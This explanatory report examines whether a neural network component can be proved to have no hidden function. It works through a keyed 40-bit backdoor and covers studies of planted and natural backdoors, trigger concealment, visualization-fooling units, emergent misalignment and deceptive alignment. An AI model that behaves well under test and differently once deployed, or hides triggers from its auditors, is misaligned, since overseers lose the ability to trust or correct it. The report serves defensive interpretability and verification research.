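# Proving that a neural network component has no hidden function

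## What a claim of no hidden function says

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a trained neural network compute. Its findings often describe what a part does, for example that a neuron responds to curves in an image or that an attention head copies names from earlier in a text. Researchers usually base these descriptions on how the part behaves on many inputs. A stronger claim is that the part does what the description states and nothing else, on any input the network could receive. The difference matters for safety because a part can match its description on a billion ordinary inputs and still do something else on one unusual input, which a person who knows that input can exploit.

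A neural network turns an image or a text into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, which are fixed once training ends, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The numbers produced along the way are called activations. A component is any part of this calculation with defined inputs and outputs. Examples include a single neuron, which outputs one number; an attention head, which moves information from one position in a text to another; a whole layer; and a circuit, which is a group of such parts that together produce some behaviour.

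Write f for the function that a component actually computes, and g for its role, the function that an explanation says it computes. The remainder is whatever the role leaves out:

r(x) = f(x) − g(x)

Current explanations leave out much of what a component does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in unrelated text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Anyone who took that description as the neuron's role would find the "John" effect in the remainder.

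Much of what an explanation omits is harmless. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time they ran the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. An explanation that covers only the strong activations therefore has a remainder almost everywhere, but that remainder makes little difference on typical text. A hidden function is a remainder that is negligible on ordinary inputs but large enough to matter on some others. A trigger is an input, or a pattern in an input, on which the hidden function acts. A backdoor is a hidden function that someone planted and knows how to trigger.

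A component deep inside a network takes activations as inputs, and the earlier layers can produce only some combinations of them. The component's reachable set is every combination of input values it can receive when the whole network runs on permitted inputs. Suppose a component has two inputs, one equal to z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the other equal to −z when z is negative and 0 otherwise. The two inputs can never both be positive, so if the component misbehaves only when they are, it has no hidden function in this network, though it might have one in another. Working out the reachable set of a real component is itself a practical obstacle.

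### Four choices

The claim that a component has no hidden function means that, for every input x in a domain D, the size of r(x) is at most a tolerance δ. One counterexample refutes the claim. Tests that find no counterexample prove it only if they cover all of D.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same kind of statement about circuits. They hold the rest of the network at constant values and ask whether the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's at every point in a set of small regions around sample inputs. They require agreement across whole regions because a circuit can match the network at any finite number of points and diverge just beside them. In their experiments on image models, even infinitesimal changes to the input broke the agreement for circuits found by earlier, sampling-based methods.

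The statement's meaning depends on four choices, of which the role is the easiest to abuse. If g is a copy of f, the remainder is zero on every input, but the proof is worthless because it explains nothing. If g is an English sentence, it has no values to subtract, so someone must first turn it into predictions. Tigges and colleagues did this by giving descriptions of neurons to a second model. The second model distinguished passages in which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, and its simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Those are good scores for a description, but a universal claim also has to account for the behavior that the descriptions don't predict.

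The domain is the set of inputs that the claim covers, such as every string of 40 bits, every text up to a certain length, or every image within a small distance of a given photograph. A large collection of text is a poor substitute for a domain because it can leave out inputs that affect a neuron strongly. A model used the same researchers' descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read).

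In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, while 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata adds that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it "only detects the Titanic" depends partly on how much weak activity one tolerates. For safety, the right tolerance depends on the layers downstream, since a remainder of 0.01 becomes 10 if the next layer multiplies it by 1,000.

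The last choice is which arithmetic the claim assumes. Proofs usually treat activations as real numbers, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. A component proved to have no remainder in real arithmetic can therefore have one when it runs on a computer.

### A hidden function with a 40-bit key

A small example shows how far testing and proof can diverge. A component takes 40 bits, x₁ to x₄₀, each of them 0 or 1. The explanation assigns it the role "output x₁". What it computes is

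f(x) = x₁ + ReLU( Σ (2kᵢ − 1)xᵢ − (|k| − 1) )

where k is a secret string of 40 bits, the key, and |k| is the number of ones in it. The sum runs over all 40 positions. ReLU is a standard nonlinear function in neural networks: it returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The extra term is thus an ordinary neuron with 40 weights.

The factor 2kᵢ − 1 equals +1 where the key has a 1 and −1 where the key has a 0. When x = k, the sum collects one point for every 1 in the key and loses none, so it equals |k|. Each position where x differs from k costs exactly one point. Either x lacks a 1 that the key has, and misses a point, or x has a 1 that the key lacks, and pays one. If x and k differ in d positions, the sum is |k| − d, and the remainder simplifies to

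r(x) = ReLU(|k| − d − |k| + 1) = ReLU(1 − d)

The distance d is 0 at x = k, so the remainder is 1 there, and d is at least 1 at every other input, so the remainder is 0. In a four-bit version with k = 1011, the extra term is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2). The input 1011 gives 3 − 2 = 1, while its neighbours 1111 and 1010 both give 2 − 2 = 0.

A tester with black-box access can run the component but not look inside it. There are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion, so a million random tests find the trigger with a probability of about 9 in 10 million. Near misses don't help the tester find the key, because an input that differs from it in one bit produces the same clean output as an input that differs in all 40. Measures of average error don't reveal the trigger either. Even if the next layer multiplies the remainder by 1,000, the mean squared error over all inputs is still below one in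 a million.

Someone with white-box access, who can also see the weights and architecture, can read the key k directly from the signs of the extra neuron's weights, which are all +1 or −1. This is a weakness of this particular design, and cryptographic backdoors can avoid it.

The example matches the definition of a backdoor for functions on n-bit inputs in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). A backdoored function differs from the original with probability at most ε on a random input, but always differs at the trigger. For functions with numerical outputs, the mean squared difference must be at most ε and the difference at the trigger must be at least 1. The 40-bit component meets the numerical version with ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ when all inputs are equally likely.

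Trained language models can hide a trigger similarly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:". Without the phrase, accuracy was about 88%, the same as it would have been without the backdoor. The phrase is four tokens long, and one model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ phrases of that length. Khilar recovered a token of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases by comparing the trained weights with those of the original model. But when the simulated attacker also trained the model to suppress the statistic that reveals the trigger, the method failed on all eight models and the backdoor still worked every time.

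### What clean tests establish

Random testing gives a statistical guarantee. If a component passes N independent random tests, one can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves on less than about 3/N of inputs. A component that misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs has a (1 − p)ᴺ chance of passing all N tests. This chance equals 5% when p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

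*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a complication can exclude, at that confidence, a complication rate above 1%, but not a lower rate.

For the 40-bit component, a million random tests that find no exceptions bound the exception rate at 3 in a million. That bound is correct, since the true rate is less than one in a trillion, but it would also allow about 3.3 million exceptions among the 1.1 trillion possible inputs. Bringing the bound below one exception would take about 3.3 trillion random tests, three times as many as it takes to try every input once.

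The rule also assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and an adversary breaks that assumption. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier and finds it accurate on sample applications. The supplier then sells loan applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits in their applications, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier always approves them. If the bank had run 100,000 clean tests, it could put the rate of such exceptions among random applications below 3 in 100,000, but the rate among applicants who buy the service would still be 100%. Expected harm depends on how often the trigger appears in use, which can't be estimated from the test distribution once somebody can choose the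 input.

### Five grades of guarantee

Guarantees about the remainder come in several strengths. The table defines five and applies each to the 40-bit component.

| Grade | What it asserts | The 40-bit component |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The remainder is zero on every input in the domain | False, because of the input k |
| Bounded | The remainder is within tolerance on every input in the domain | True for a tolerance of 1 or more, false for any smaller one |
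| Average-case | Exceptions have probability at most ε under a stated distribution | True with ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ if all inputs are equally likely |
| Computational | No efficient search finds an exception | True for black-box searches if the key is long enough, false for anyone who reads the weights |
| Per-input | This particular output is safe | True for every input except k |

An exact guarantee implies all the others, and a bounded one implies the last three at the same tolerance. The order among those three is less obvious. An average-case guarantee does not protect against people who know where to look, as in the bank example. A computational guarantee implies that exceptions are very rare under every distribution that a program can sample quickly, because drawing inputs at random is itself an efficient search and would otherwise find one. Goldwasser and colleagues use this reasoning to show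 that a classifier with a well-hidden backdoor is as accurate on ordinary data as the clean original.

The same fact shows the weakness of the computational grade. The exception may still exist, and whoever planted it does not need to search for it. "Efficient" also has a strict meaning only for a family of problems of growing size, where it describes a search whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Given enough time, a tester can try every 40-bit key, though each additional bit doubles the work.

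The per-input grade covers only the input at hand and does not certify the component. For the 40-bit component, we can check an input by simply comparing the output with x₁. Real cases are harder because nobody has a trusted copy of the role to compare with. In the setting that Christiano and colleagues study, the defender receives a function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger without knowing whether the function is the original or the backdoored version. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article from the Alignment Research Center, calls this dynamic detection. Static detection means trying to judge a model without reference to any input.

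### Planted and unplanned hidden functions

An exact or bounded guarantee rules out hidden functions regardless of their origin. For the weaker grades, the origin matters a good deal because it affects who knows the trigger and how often it occurs by chance.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) treats a planted trigger condition as a function that returns 1 on triggers and 0 on everything else. Planting succeeds only if the model misbehaves on nearly all triggers and almost no other inputs, since a fault that appears on every input is not hidden. Kaneko lists the routes by which the condition can enter a model: the labels of poisoned training examples, training inputs optimised for the purpose, the random numbers used in training, direct edits to the weights, a secret supplied when the model runs, and an outside service that the model consults. How well a planter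 can conceal the condition depends on the route.

Ordinary training also produces hidden functions that nobody intended. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models trained normally on clean data and found 315 triggers that worked like planted ones. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews flipped one model's classification of 90% of the test samples. A patch covering 0.9% of an image made another model assign 93.8% of test images to the same wrong class. Tao and colleagues call these natural backdoors and trace them mainly to the composition of the training data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) uses the same term for similar weaknesses in models that process code. Under the definitions above, they are hidden functions but not backdoors, since nobody planted them, though an attacker who finds one can still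 use it.

Large commercial models have such triggers too. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found this and many similar failures with an automated search that only runs the models. The paper attributes them to accidental patterns in the training data. Some feature of the wording coincides with contradicting the user in one batch of examples, and the model learns to respond to that feature instead of the reason for contradicting. Rewording the prompts lowered the failure rate only slightly. These triggers are therefore broad enough for a search through ordinary language to find, unlike the 40-bit key.

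Some hidden functions fall between planted and accidental because they are side effects of data known to be bad. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model then gave no harmful or hostile answers to general questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none for a road trip. In another experiment, the training data was 90% insecure computer code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard test questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% with an added instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data. The researchers chose the bad data, but they did not train the model to give such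 answers to questions unrelated to cooking or code.

Even when nobody planned a hidden function, its trigger may not turn up at random. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training in order to get the chance to behave differently later. The trigger would then be any sign that training is over. ARC treats this as a special kind of backdoor in which the training process takes the place of the adversary. It admits that the comparison is difficult because an adversary without constraints always wins, while any particular constraint may be unrealistic. If such a system existed, the 3/N rule would fail for the same reason as at the bank, because all the tests would come from situations in which the system behaves well.

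## What ablation and probing experiments can and cannot rule out

Most of the evidence for a component's role comes from four kinds of experiment. Researchers observe its output on test inputs, delete it, swap its activations between runs, and search for inputs that activate it.

The simplest way to study a component is to run the network on a large collection of text or images and gather the inputs that activate the component most strongly. A person or a second model then looks for what those inputs have in common. Feature visualization instead constructs an input by starting from random noise and changing it step by step to raise the activation. Ablation deletes the component, usually by replacing its output with zero or its average value, and measures how the network's predictions change. Activation patching runs the network on two inputs, copies the component's activation from the first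 run into the second, and checks whether the second run's answer changes to match the first's.

| Experiment | Inputs it samples | Hidden function it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest-activating examples | The top of the activation range in one corpus | One whose trigger is absent from the corpus, or that acts at moderate activation |
| Feature visualization | Inputs along the search's path to a maximum | One that acts away from the maximum, or at a maximum the search cannot reach |
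| Ablation | Prompts from a corpus or a single task | One that is dormant on all of those prompts, so that deleting it changes nothing |
| Activation patching | Pairs of prompts, often built from templates | One that no prompt in any pair triggers |

The 40-bit component would pass all four. Its extra neuron outputs 0 on every input except the key, so ablating the neuron or patching its activation replaces one 0 with another. Feature visualization could in principle find a key that begins with a 1, because the component outputs 2 there, its highest output. But the search follows slopes, and the extra neuron's output is flat at 0 until the input is almost equal to the key. An attacker can also subtract the neuron's output instead of adding it, so that the component outputs 0 at the same key, as it does on half of all ordinary inputs.

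Patching can also raise false alarms. In the earlier example, the component's two inputs are never both positive. If a researcher copies the positive input from a run where z is positive into a run where z is negative, both become positive. Any misbehaviour that follows is not a hidden function of this network, because no permitted input produces that combination.

A fifth method, probing, trains a small classifier to predict some property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, from a component's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probing and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard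 analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a claim of no hidden function, the alternative to exclude is that the component performs its known role but also does something else when a trigger is present.

### What a component's maximum reveals

Even a perfect feature visualization reveals little about the rest of a component's behaviour. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) proves this for a component f whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the method finds the exact inputs with the highest and lowest outputs, and also reports those outputs. An observer can then use any rule to predict f(x) for every x from these two inputs and two outputs.

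An observer with no insight at all can predict the midpoint between the highest and lowest outputs every time, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every f there is another function f′ of the same kind, with the same four facts, for which

max over x of |f′(x) − prediction(x)| ≥ (f′max − f′min) / 2

The result holds for neural networks, including trained ones, and for functions that only increase. For example, suppose a function f of one input rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. It could stay near 0 until just before x = 1, or jump close to 1 just after x = 0. These two versions have the same extremes but differ by almost 1 in the middle, so any prediction there is off by nearly 0.5 or more for at least one of them. A second theorem shows that the observer cannot even reliably tell whether f(x) is closer to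 the maximum or the minimum. Both kinds of prediction are reliable for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input.

These worst-case results don't show that visualizations mislead about a typical neuron, but they matter here because a hidden function is a worst case. Geirhos and colleagues built hidden functions into two networks. In the first, an image classifier, they inserted a circuit that detects whether its input is a natural image or a synthetic visualization. The visualization of a unit that responded to feathers in photographs then showed a donut. When they rearranged the visualizations of the whole last layer this way, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In the second network, they added units that did not activate on natural images but made all 512 visualizations in a layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy. By this report's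 definition, those units have a hidden function whose trigger is the visualization procedure itself.

Geirhos and colleagues also checked a network that nobody had manipulated. Through the first two-thirds of its layers, photographs of a class and that class's visualization produced activations about as different as those produced by photographs of two different classes. They therefore recommend feature visualization for exploring a network, but not for confirming an explanation.

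### The copy suppression head

Attention head L10H7 is one of 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) believed that their paper, *Copy Suppression*, gave the most comprehensive description of any language model component up to then. Researchers had already noticed that the head made the correct answer less likely on certain narrow tasks. McDougall and colleagues explained this with one mechanism. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

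Part of the evidence comes from the weights and covers the model's whole vocabulary, which no sample of text would do. For 84.7% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.7%, when the model predicts the token, the head attends most strongly to that same token. But the calculation takes each token in isolation, while the activations that reach the head on real text mix information about many tokens. The simplified inputs often gave noticeably different attention from those activations.

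The researchers then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0 when the two are identical. Averaged over a large sample of web text,

share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed) = 76.9%

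How much of L10H7's effect copy suppression explains depends on the measure. It explains 82% when judged by the net effect on the model's loss, but 45% if increases and decreases in loss cannot cancel out. The same procedure also gave many other heads scores above 50%, though none matched L10H7, so a score of 50% is weak evidence that a head suppresses copying.

Some of L10H7's unexplained effect looks like copy suppression that was defined too narrowly. The head often suppresses a related form of an earlier word most strongly, such as "prison" after "prisons". McDougall and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the head's attention could depend only on the words the model was currently predicting. This explained 25% of the head's effect, or 61% once they allowed for related words and fitted two adjustment numbers for each token. They took the shortfall as a sign that L10H7 has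 other important functions. But in 39 of the 57 worst failures among 6,000 cases, the head attended most to a capitalised word, which suggested copy suppression that the test had missed. They could not explain precisely when copy suppression occurs or how strong it is.

The unexplained 23.1% is an average over web text, so the head's response to a phrase that never occurs in that text doesn't affect the figure. Even if the explained share were 100%, a head could still have a hidden function triggered by such a phrase.

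Ablation can also understate what a component does, even on the prompts tested, because other components can compensate for its removal and reduce the change in the final answer. McDougall and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, say John and Mary, and stop just before naming the person Mary gives something to. Three heads then copy the name "John" to the output. When the researchers deleted all three, L10H7 and a similar head accounted for 39% of the compensation, because they normally suppress the copied name and no longer had one to suppress.

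A component with one role can also appear to have several. On repeated sequences of random tokens, L10H7 suppresses the continuation that the repetition suggests, which earlier work had attributed to a separate type of head. McDougall and colleagues concluded that the labels from different tasks described one general pattern. It is harder to rule out overlooking a real function, because connections that seem unused may still affect the output on some inputs. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) note in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that large weights can connect parts of a network that never interact on ordinary data. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Most such connections are probably a harmless by-product of fitting many features into limited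 space, but an unusual input might activate both features.

### One main job

Evidence from late 2026 makes neurons look much simpler than most researchers had thought. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 7% of neurons have two related jobs, besides the roughly 90% that have one main job. Many extra jobs grow out of the original one. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

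The words "at once" matter because a neuron that contributes one concept in most texts and an unrelated one in a few would pass that test every time. Tigges and colleagues address this more directly by grouping a neuron's activations according to how it interacts with the rest of the network. Most neurons have a single group, or one that far outweighs the others. Some have several unrelated functions, such as a neuron used mainly for Colorado and rarely for tornadoes.

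"One main job" is therefore a much weaker claim than "no other job". A neuron's main job is the one that matters most on the sampled text, and the neuron may also have any number of rare jobs. The 40-bit component does its main job on more than 99.9999999999% of inputs. Real corpora cover a far smaller share of possible inputs than that. A corpus of 10 billion tokens contains at most 10 billion four-token sequences, while the vocabulary in Khilar's experiment allows about 600 million times as many.

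Critics questioned the coverage of Goodfire's second report within days. The forum writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which prompts the findings rest on and proposed trying gibberish, malicious prompts and the rare "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely. These are also natural places to hide a trigger. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether weak activations matter as little in other models. Tigges and colleagues had kept about 7.8% of neurons in one model with a 2.9% increase in loss. For the same increase, models in Google's Gemma 3 family had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9%, and the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. The amount of weak activity that an explanation can safely ignore therefore varies considerably between models.

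Neuron-level evidence can still help find hidden functions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that examining neurons helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that have had extra training. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appear to hide the knowledge instead. Finding a hidden behaviour proves that it exists, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that there is nothing to find.

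### The price of evidence about a mechanism

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of which claims about a network's internal workings a finite experiment can establish, and how much experimentation they require. In this theory, an experiment is a set of actions, each of which prepares a state of the network, lets the network run, and records some of the results. A certificate is a rule for deciding when to assert a claim, and the probability that it asserts a false claim must be at most α, whatever the true mechanism.

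The central quantity is the information distance D*. Write θ for the true mechanism and θ′ for any mechanism that would make the claim false. Let P(a, θ) be the probability distribution of results when the experimenter takes action a, and w(a) the share of trials that use that action. Then

D*(θ) = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ w(a) · KL( P(a, θ) ‖ P(a, θ′) ) ]

The sum is over all available actions. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since the mechanisms θ′ may approach a limit without reaching it.) D* is the evidence per trial that distinguishes the true mechanism from the most similar one that would falsify the claim, when the experimenter divides the trials optimally among the actions.

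He and colleagues prove that if D* is positive, any certificate that is sure to eventually assert the claim needs an average of at least log(1/α)/D* trials. If D* is 0, no certificate can assert the claim with probability above α, however many trials it uses.

Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of attention heads changes the answer in more than 90% of cases, and the true rate is 94%. The closest falsifying mechanism has a rate of exactly 90%, and the formula gives

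D* = 0.94 · ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 · ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102

For α = 5%, the minimum is ln(20)/0.0102, or about 293 trials. If the true rate were 91%, the minimum would rise to about 5,200, because it grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap.

Tests of the theory used seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, with tasks such as recalling a country's capital. Each claim stated that some set of at most k attention heads is enough to carry the answer, meaning that patching those heads from another prompt changes the answer at a stated rate. Of 223 claims, 220 were certified, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within a range registered in advance. This method improves on measuring a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts, which, with 100 prompts, accepted claims that were false by half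 a percentage point 38% of the time.

Each of the 220 claims is that a suitable set of heads exists, so finding one such set is enough to establish it. He and colleagues also certified 118 claims that no smaller set is enough, which required evidence against every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. Even these claims don't cover every input, because the success rate is an average over randomly drawn prompts. A pair that carries the answer only after a trigger phrase would still count as insufficient.

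### Why no number of trials proves absence

The theorem of He and colleagues has a consequence for hidden functions that they do not report. Let θ be a component with no hidden function, and let θ′ be the same component with an added neuron that acts only on some trigger. Suppose that none of the experiment's actions activates that neuron. Every action then produces the same distribution of results under θ and θ′, so each KL term is 0, and their sum is 0 however the experimenter divides the trials among the actions. Because the claim of absence is false for θ′, D* = 0.

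By the theorem, a certificate with a 5% error limit can then declare the component clean at most 5% of the time, even if the component really is clean. A rule that ignored the data and declared it clean at random 5% of the time would do just as well. The experimenter has to prepare different states, because more trials or more precise measurements of the same states do not help. Without knowing the trigger, the experimenter cannot tell which states are missing.

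Random inputs do slightly better. Suppose the experiment tests randomly drawn inputs, records whether each one passes, and the claim is that fewer than a fraction p of inputs fail. If none fail, the closest mechanism that would falsify the claim fails on exactly a fraction p, so D* = −ln(1 − p), or about p when p is small. At α = 5% the experiment needs about 3/p trials, so the 3/N rule is a special case of the theorem. The number of trials needed grows without limit as p approaches 0.

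The argument works only if the experimenter cannot rule out θ′ beforehand. If the component is known to compute a weighted sum of d inputs plus a constant, then d + 1 well-chosen measurements determine its output everywhere, so it cannot contain an undetected trigger. A single ReLU of unknown form removes that guarantee, as the 40-bit component shows.

An experimenter with white-box access can also dismiss θ′ by reading the weights, because the added neuron would appear there. He et al. point out that experiments are still necessary, because there are too many prompts to try. But the function is now fully known, so working out what it does on untested inputs is a problem of computation rather than statistics.

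## Checking every input

The most direct way to do that computation is exhaustive enumeration, which means running the component on every input in the domain and checking that each output stays within the role's tolerance. This doesn't require understanding how the component works, and it always gives an answer if there is time to finish. However, most components have far too many inputs to check this way.

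### A complete check of 16 inputs

The four-bit version of the component with a secret key is small enough to check by hand. Its role is "output x₁", its key is 1011, and its remainder is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2). The table gives the number inside the ReLU for every input.

| | x₃x₄ = 00 | x₃x₄ = 01 | x₃x₄ = 10 | x₃x₄ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ = 00 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ = 01 | −3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
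| x₁x₂ = 10 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ = 11 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

ReLU turns the negative numbers into 0, so the remainder is 1 at the input 1011 and 0 at the other 15 inputs. This proves that the component has exactly one trigger and that its remainder never exceeds 1.

Suppose the component sits in a network whose earlier layers never set x₃ and x₄ to 1 together. The last column then no longer applies, and none of the remaining 12 entries is positive, so the same table proves that the component outputs exactly x₁ on every input it can receive. This proof also relies on what the earlier layers do, so it no longer holds if someone retrains them.

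### How long the list gets

| Inputs to check | Number | Time at a billion checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 | 113² = 12,769 | 13 microseconds |
| Pairs of GPT-2 tokens | 50,257², about 2.5 billion | 2.5 seconds |
| Strings of 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| Triples of GPT-2 tokens | 50,257³, about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 35 hours |
| Sequences of four GPT-2 tokens | 50,257⁴, about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 200 years |
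| Bit patterns of a vector of 768 16-bit numbers | 2¹²²⁸⁸, about 10³⁶⁹⁹ | More than 10³⁶⁸² years |

At this speed a 40-bit key is no protection, but a 64-bit key would take up to 585 years to find.

The first row comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues' *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, so the count returns to 0 after 112. They used 30% of the 12,769 pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network turns each number into angles, adds the angles and converts the result back into a number. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

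Explained variance is an average, so it can be high even if the formula is far off on one input, and testing every input doesn't change that. Suppose a formula explains 85% of a neuron's variance across all 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the missing 15% all comes from one pair. The formula's error on that pair would be √(0.15 × 12,769), or about 44 standard deviations of the neuron's activation. A guarantee requires the largest error, which could be computed from the same 12,769 runs.

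The check must also cover the component's own outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that networks can learn other algorithms for modular addition, or several in parallel. Two networks can therefore give the right answer to all 12,769 sums while their neurons do different things.

### What a deeper component receives

In the modular-addition network, a component's reachable set is easy to find by running the network on all 12,769 pairs and recording the inputs the component receives. In GPT-2 small, a component beyond the first layer receives one vector of 768 numbers for each position in the text. If each number has 16 bits, a single vector has 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible bit patterns.

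Most of those patterns may never occur, but it is hard to show which ones. GPT-2 accepts texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and there are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ texts of that length, far more than the number of bit patterns. Counting the texts therefore does not rule out any patterns. Counting helps only with very short texts. The vector at the third position depends on three tokens, so it can take at most 1.3 × 10¹⁴ values.

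Researchers can get around the problem by checking a larger set that is easier to describe, such as all vectors whose entries lie between −10 and 10. If the larger set contains the reachable set and the component passes, the proof is valid. A failure is harder to interpret because the input that caused it may never occur, like 1011 in the network that never sets x₃ and x₄ together. Researchers could instead record the activations that real texts produce and check those. Every recorded input is reachable, but the recorded inputs are again only a sample of the reachable set.

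Some networks have a reachable set small enough to compute exactly. *Spec2Weights* (2026) describes networks whose weights a language model writes from a specification. One of them, with 6,889 parameters, finds genes in DNA. It reads the sequence in steps and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. To prove the network correct, a program starts a list with the initial state. From each state on the list, it tries every possible next input and adds any new state it reaches. It stops when no input leads to a new state. For this network the list has three states, so the search takes less than a second, and it covers DNA sequences of every length.

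Checking every input is possible because the network is designed so that its activations take few values, which nothing guarantees in an ordinary trained network. The proofs in *Spec2Weights* also hold only for inputs that meet stated conditions, and on other inputs the networks give wrong answers without warning.

### Splitting an attention head into two tables

Attention heads in the first layer are easier to check than later ones because no information has moved between positions yet, so the vector at each position depends only on the token there and the position itself.

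An attention head has two parts that we can study separately. The query-key part gives each pair of tokens a score, which determines how strongly one attends to the other. The output-value part determines what the attended token contributes to the prediction. If we ignore position, each part is a table with one row and one column per token, which for GPT-2 means about 2.5 billion entries. Including position raises the number of query-key pairs to about 2.6 × 10¹⁵, which would take about a month to check at a billion per second.

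The two tables determine what the head does on all 10⁴⁸¹⁴ texts. Let s(a, b) be the score when token a attends to token b, and let v(b, c) be the amount that attending to b adds directly to the score of c as the next token. For a text b₁, …, bₙ that ends in the token a, the head's direct effect on c is

Σⱼ wⱼ · v(bⱼ, c), where wⱼ = exp(s(a, bⱼ)) / Σᵢ exp(s(a, bᵢ))

The weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1, so the effect is a weighted average of entries in the second table and cannot exceed the largest of them. Checking that all 2.5 billion entries are at most δ therefore proves that the head never directly raises any token's score by more than δ, for any text the model accepts.

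Claims about where the head attends are harder to prove because attention weights depend on the whole text. A token with score 5 gets 99% of the attention if the only other token has score 0, but only 13% if there are 1,023 other tokens with score 0. A head can therefore attend as claimed on short texts and fail to on long ones, even when every entry in its tables is as expected.

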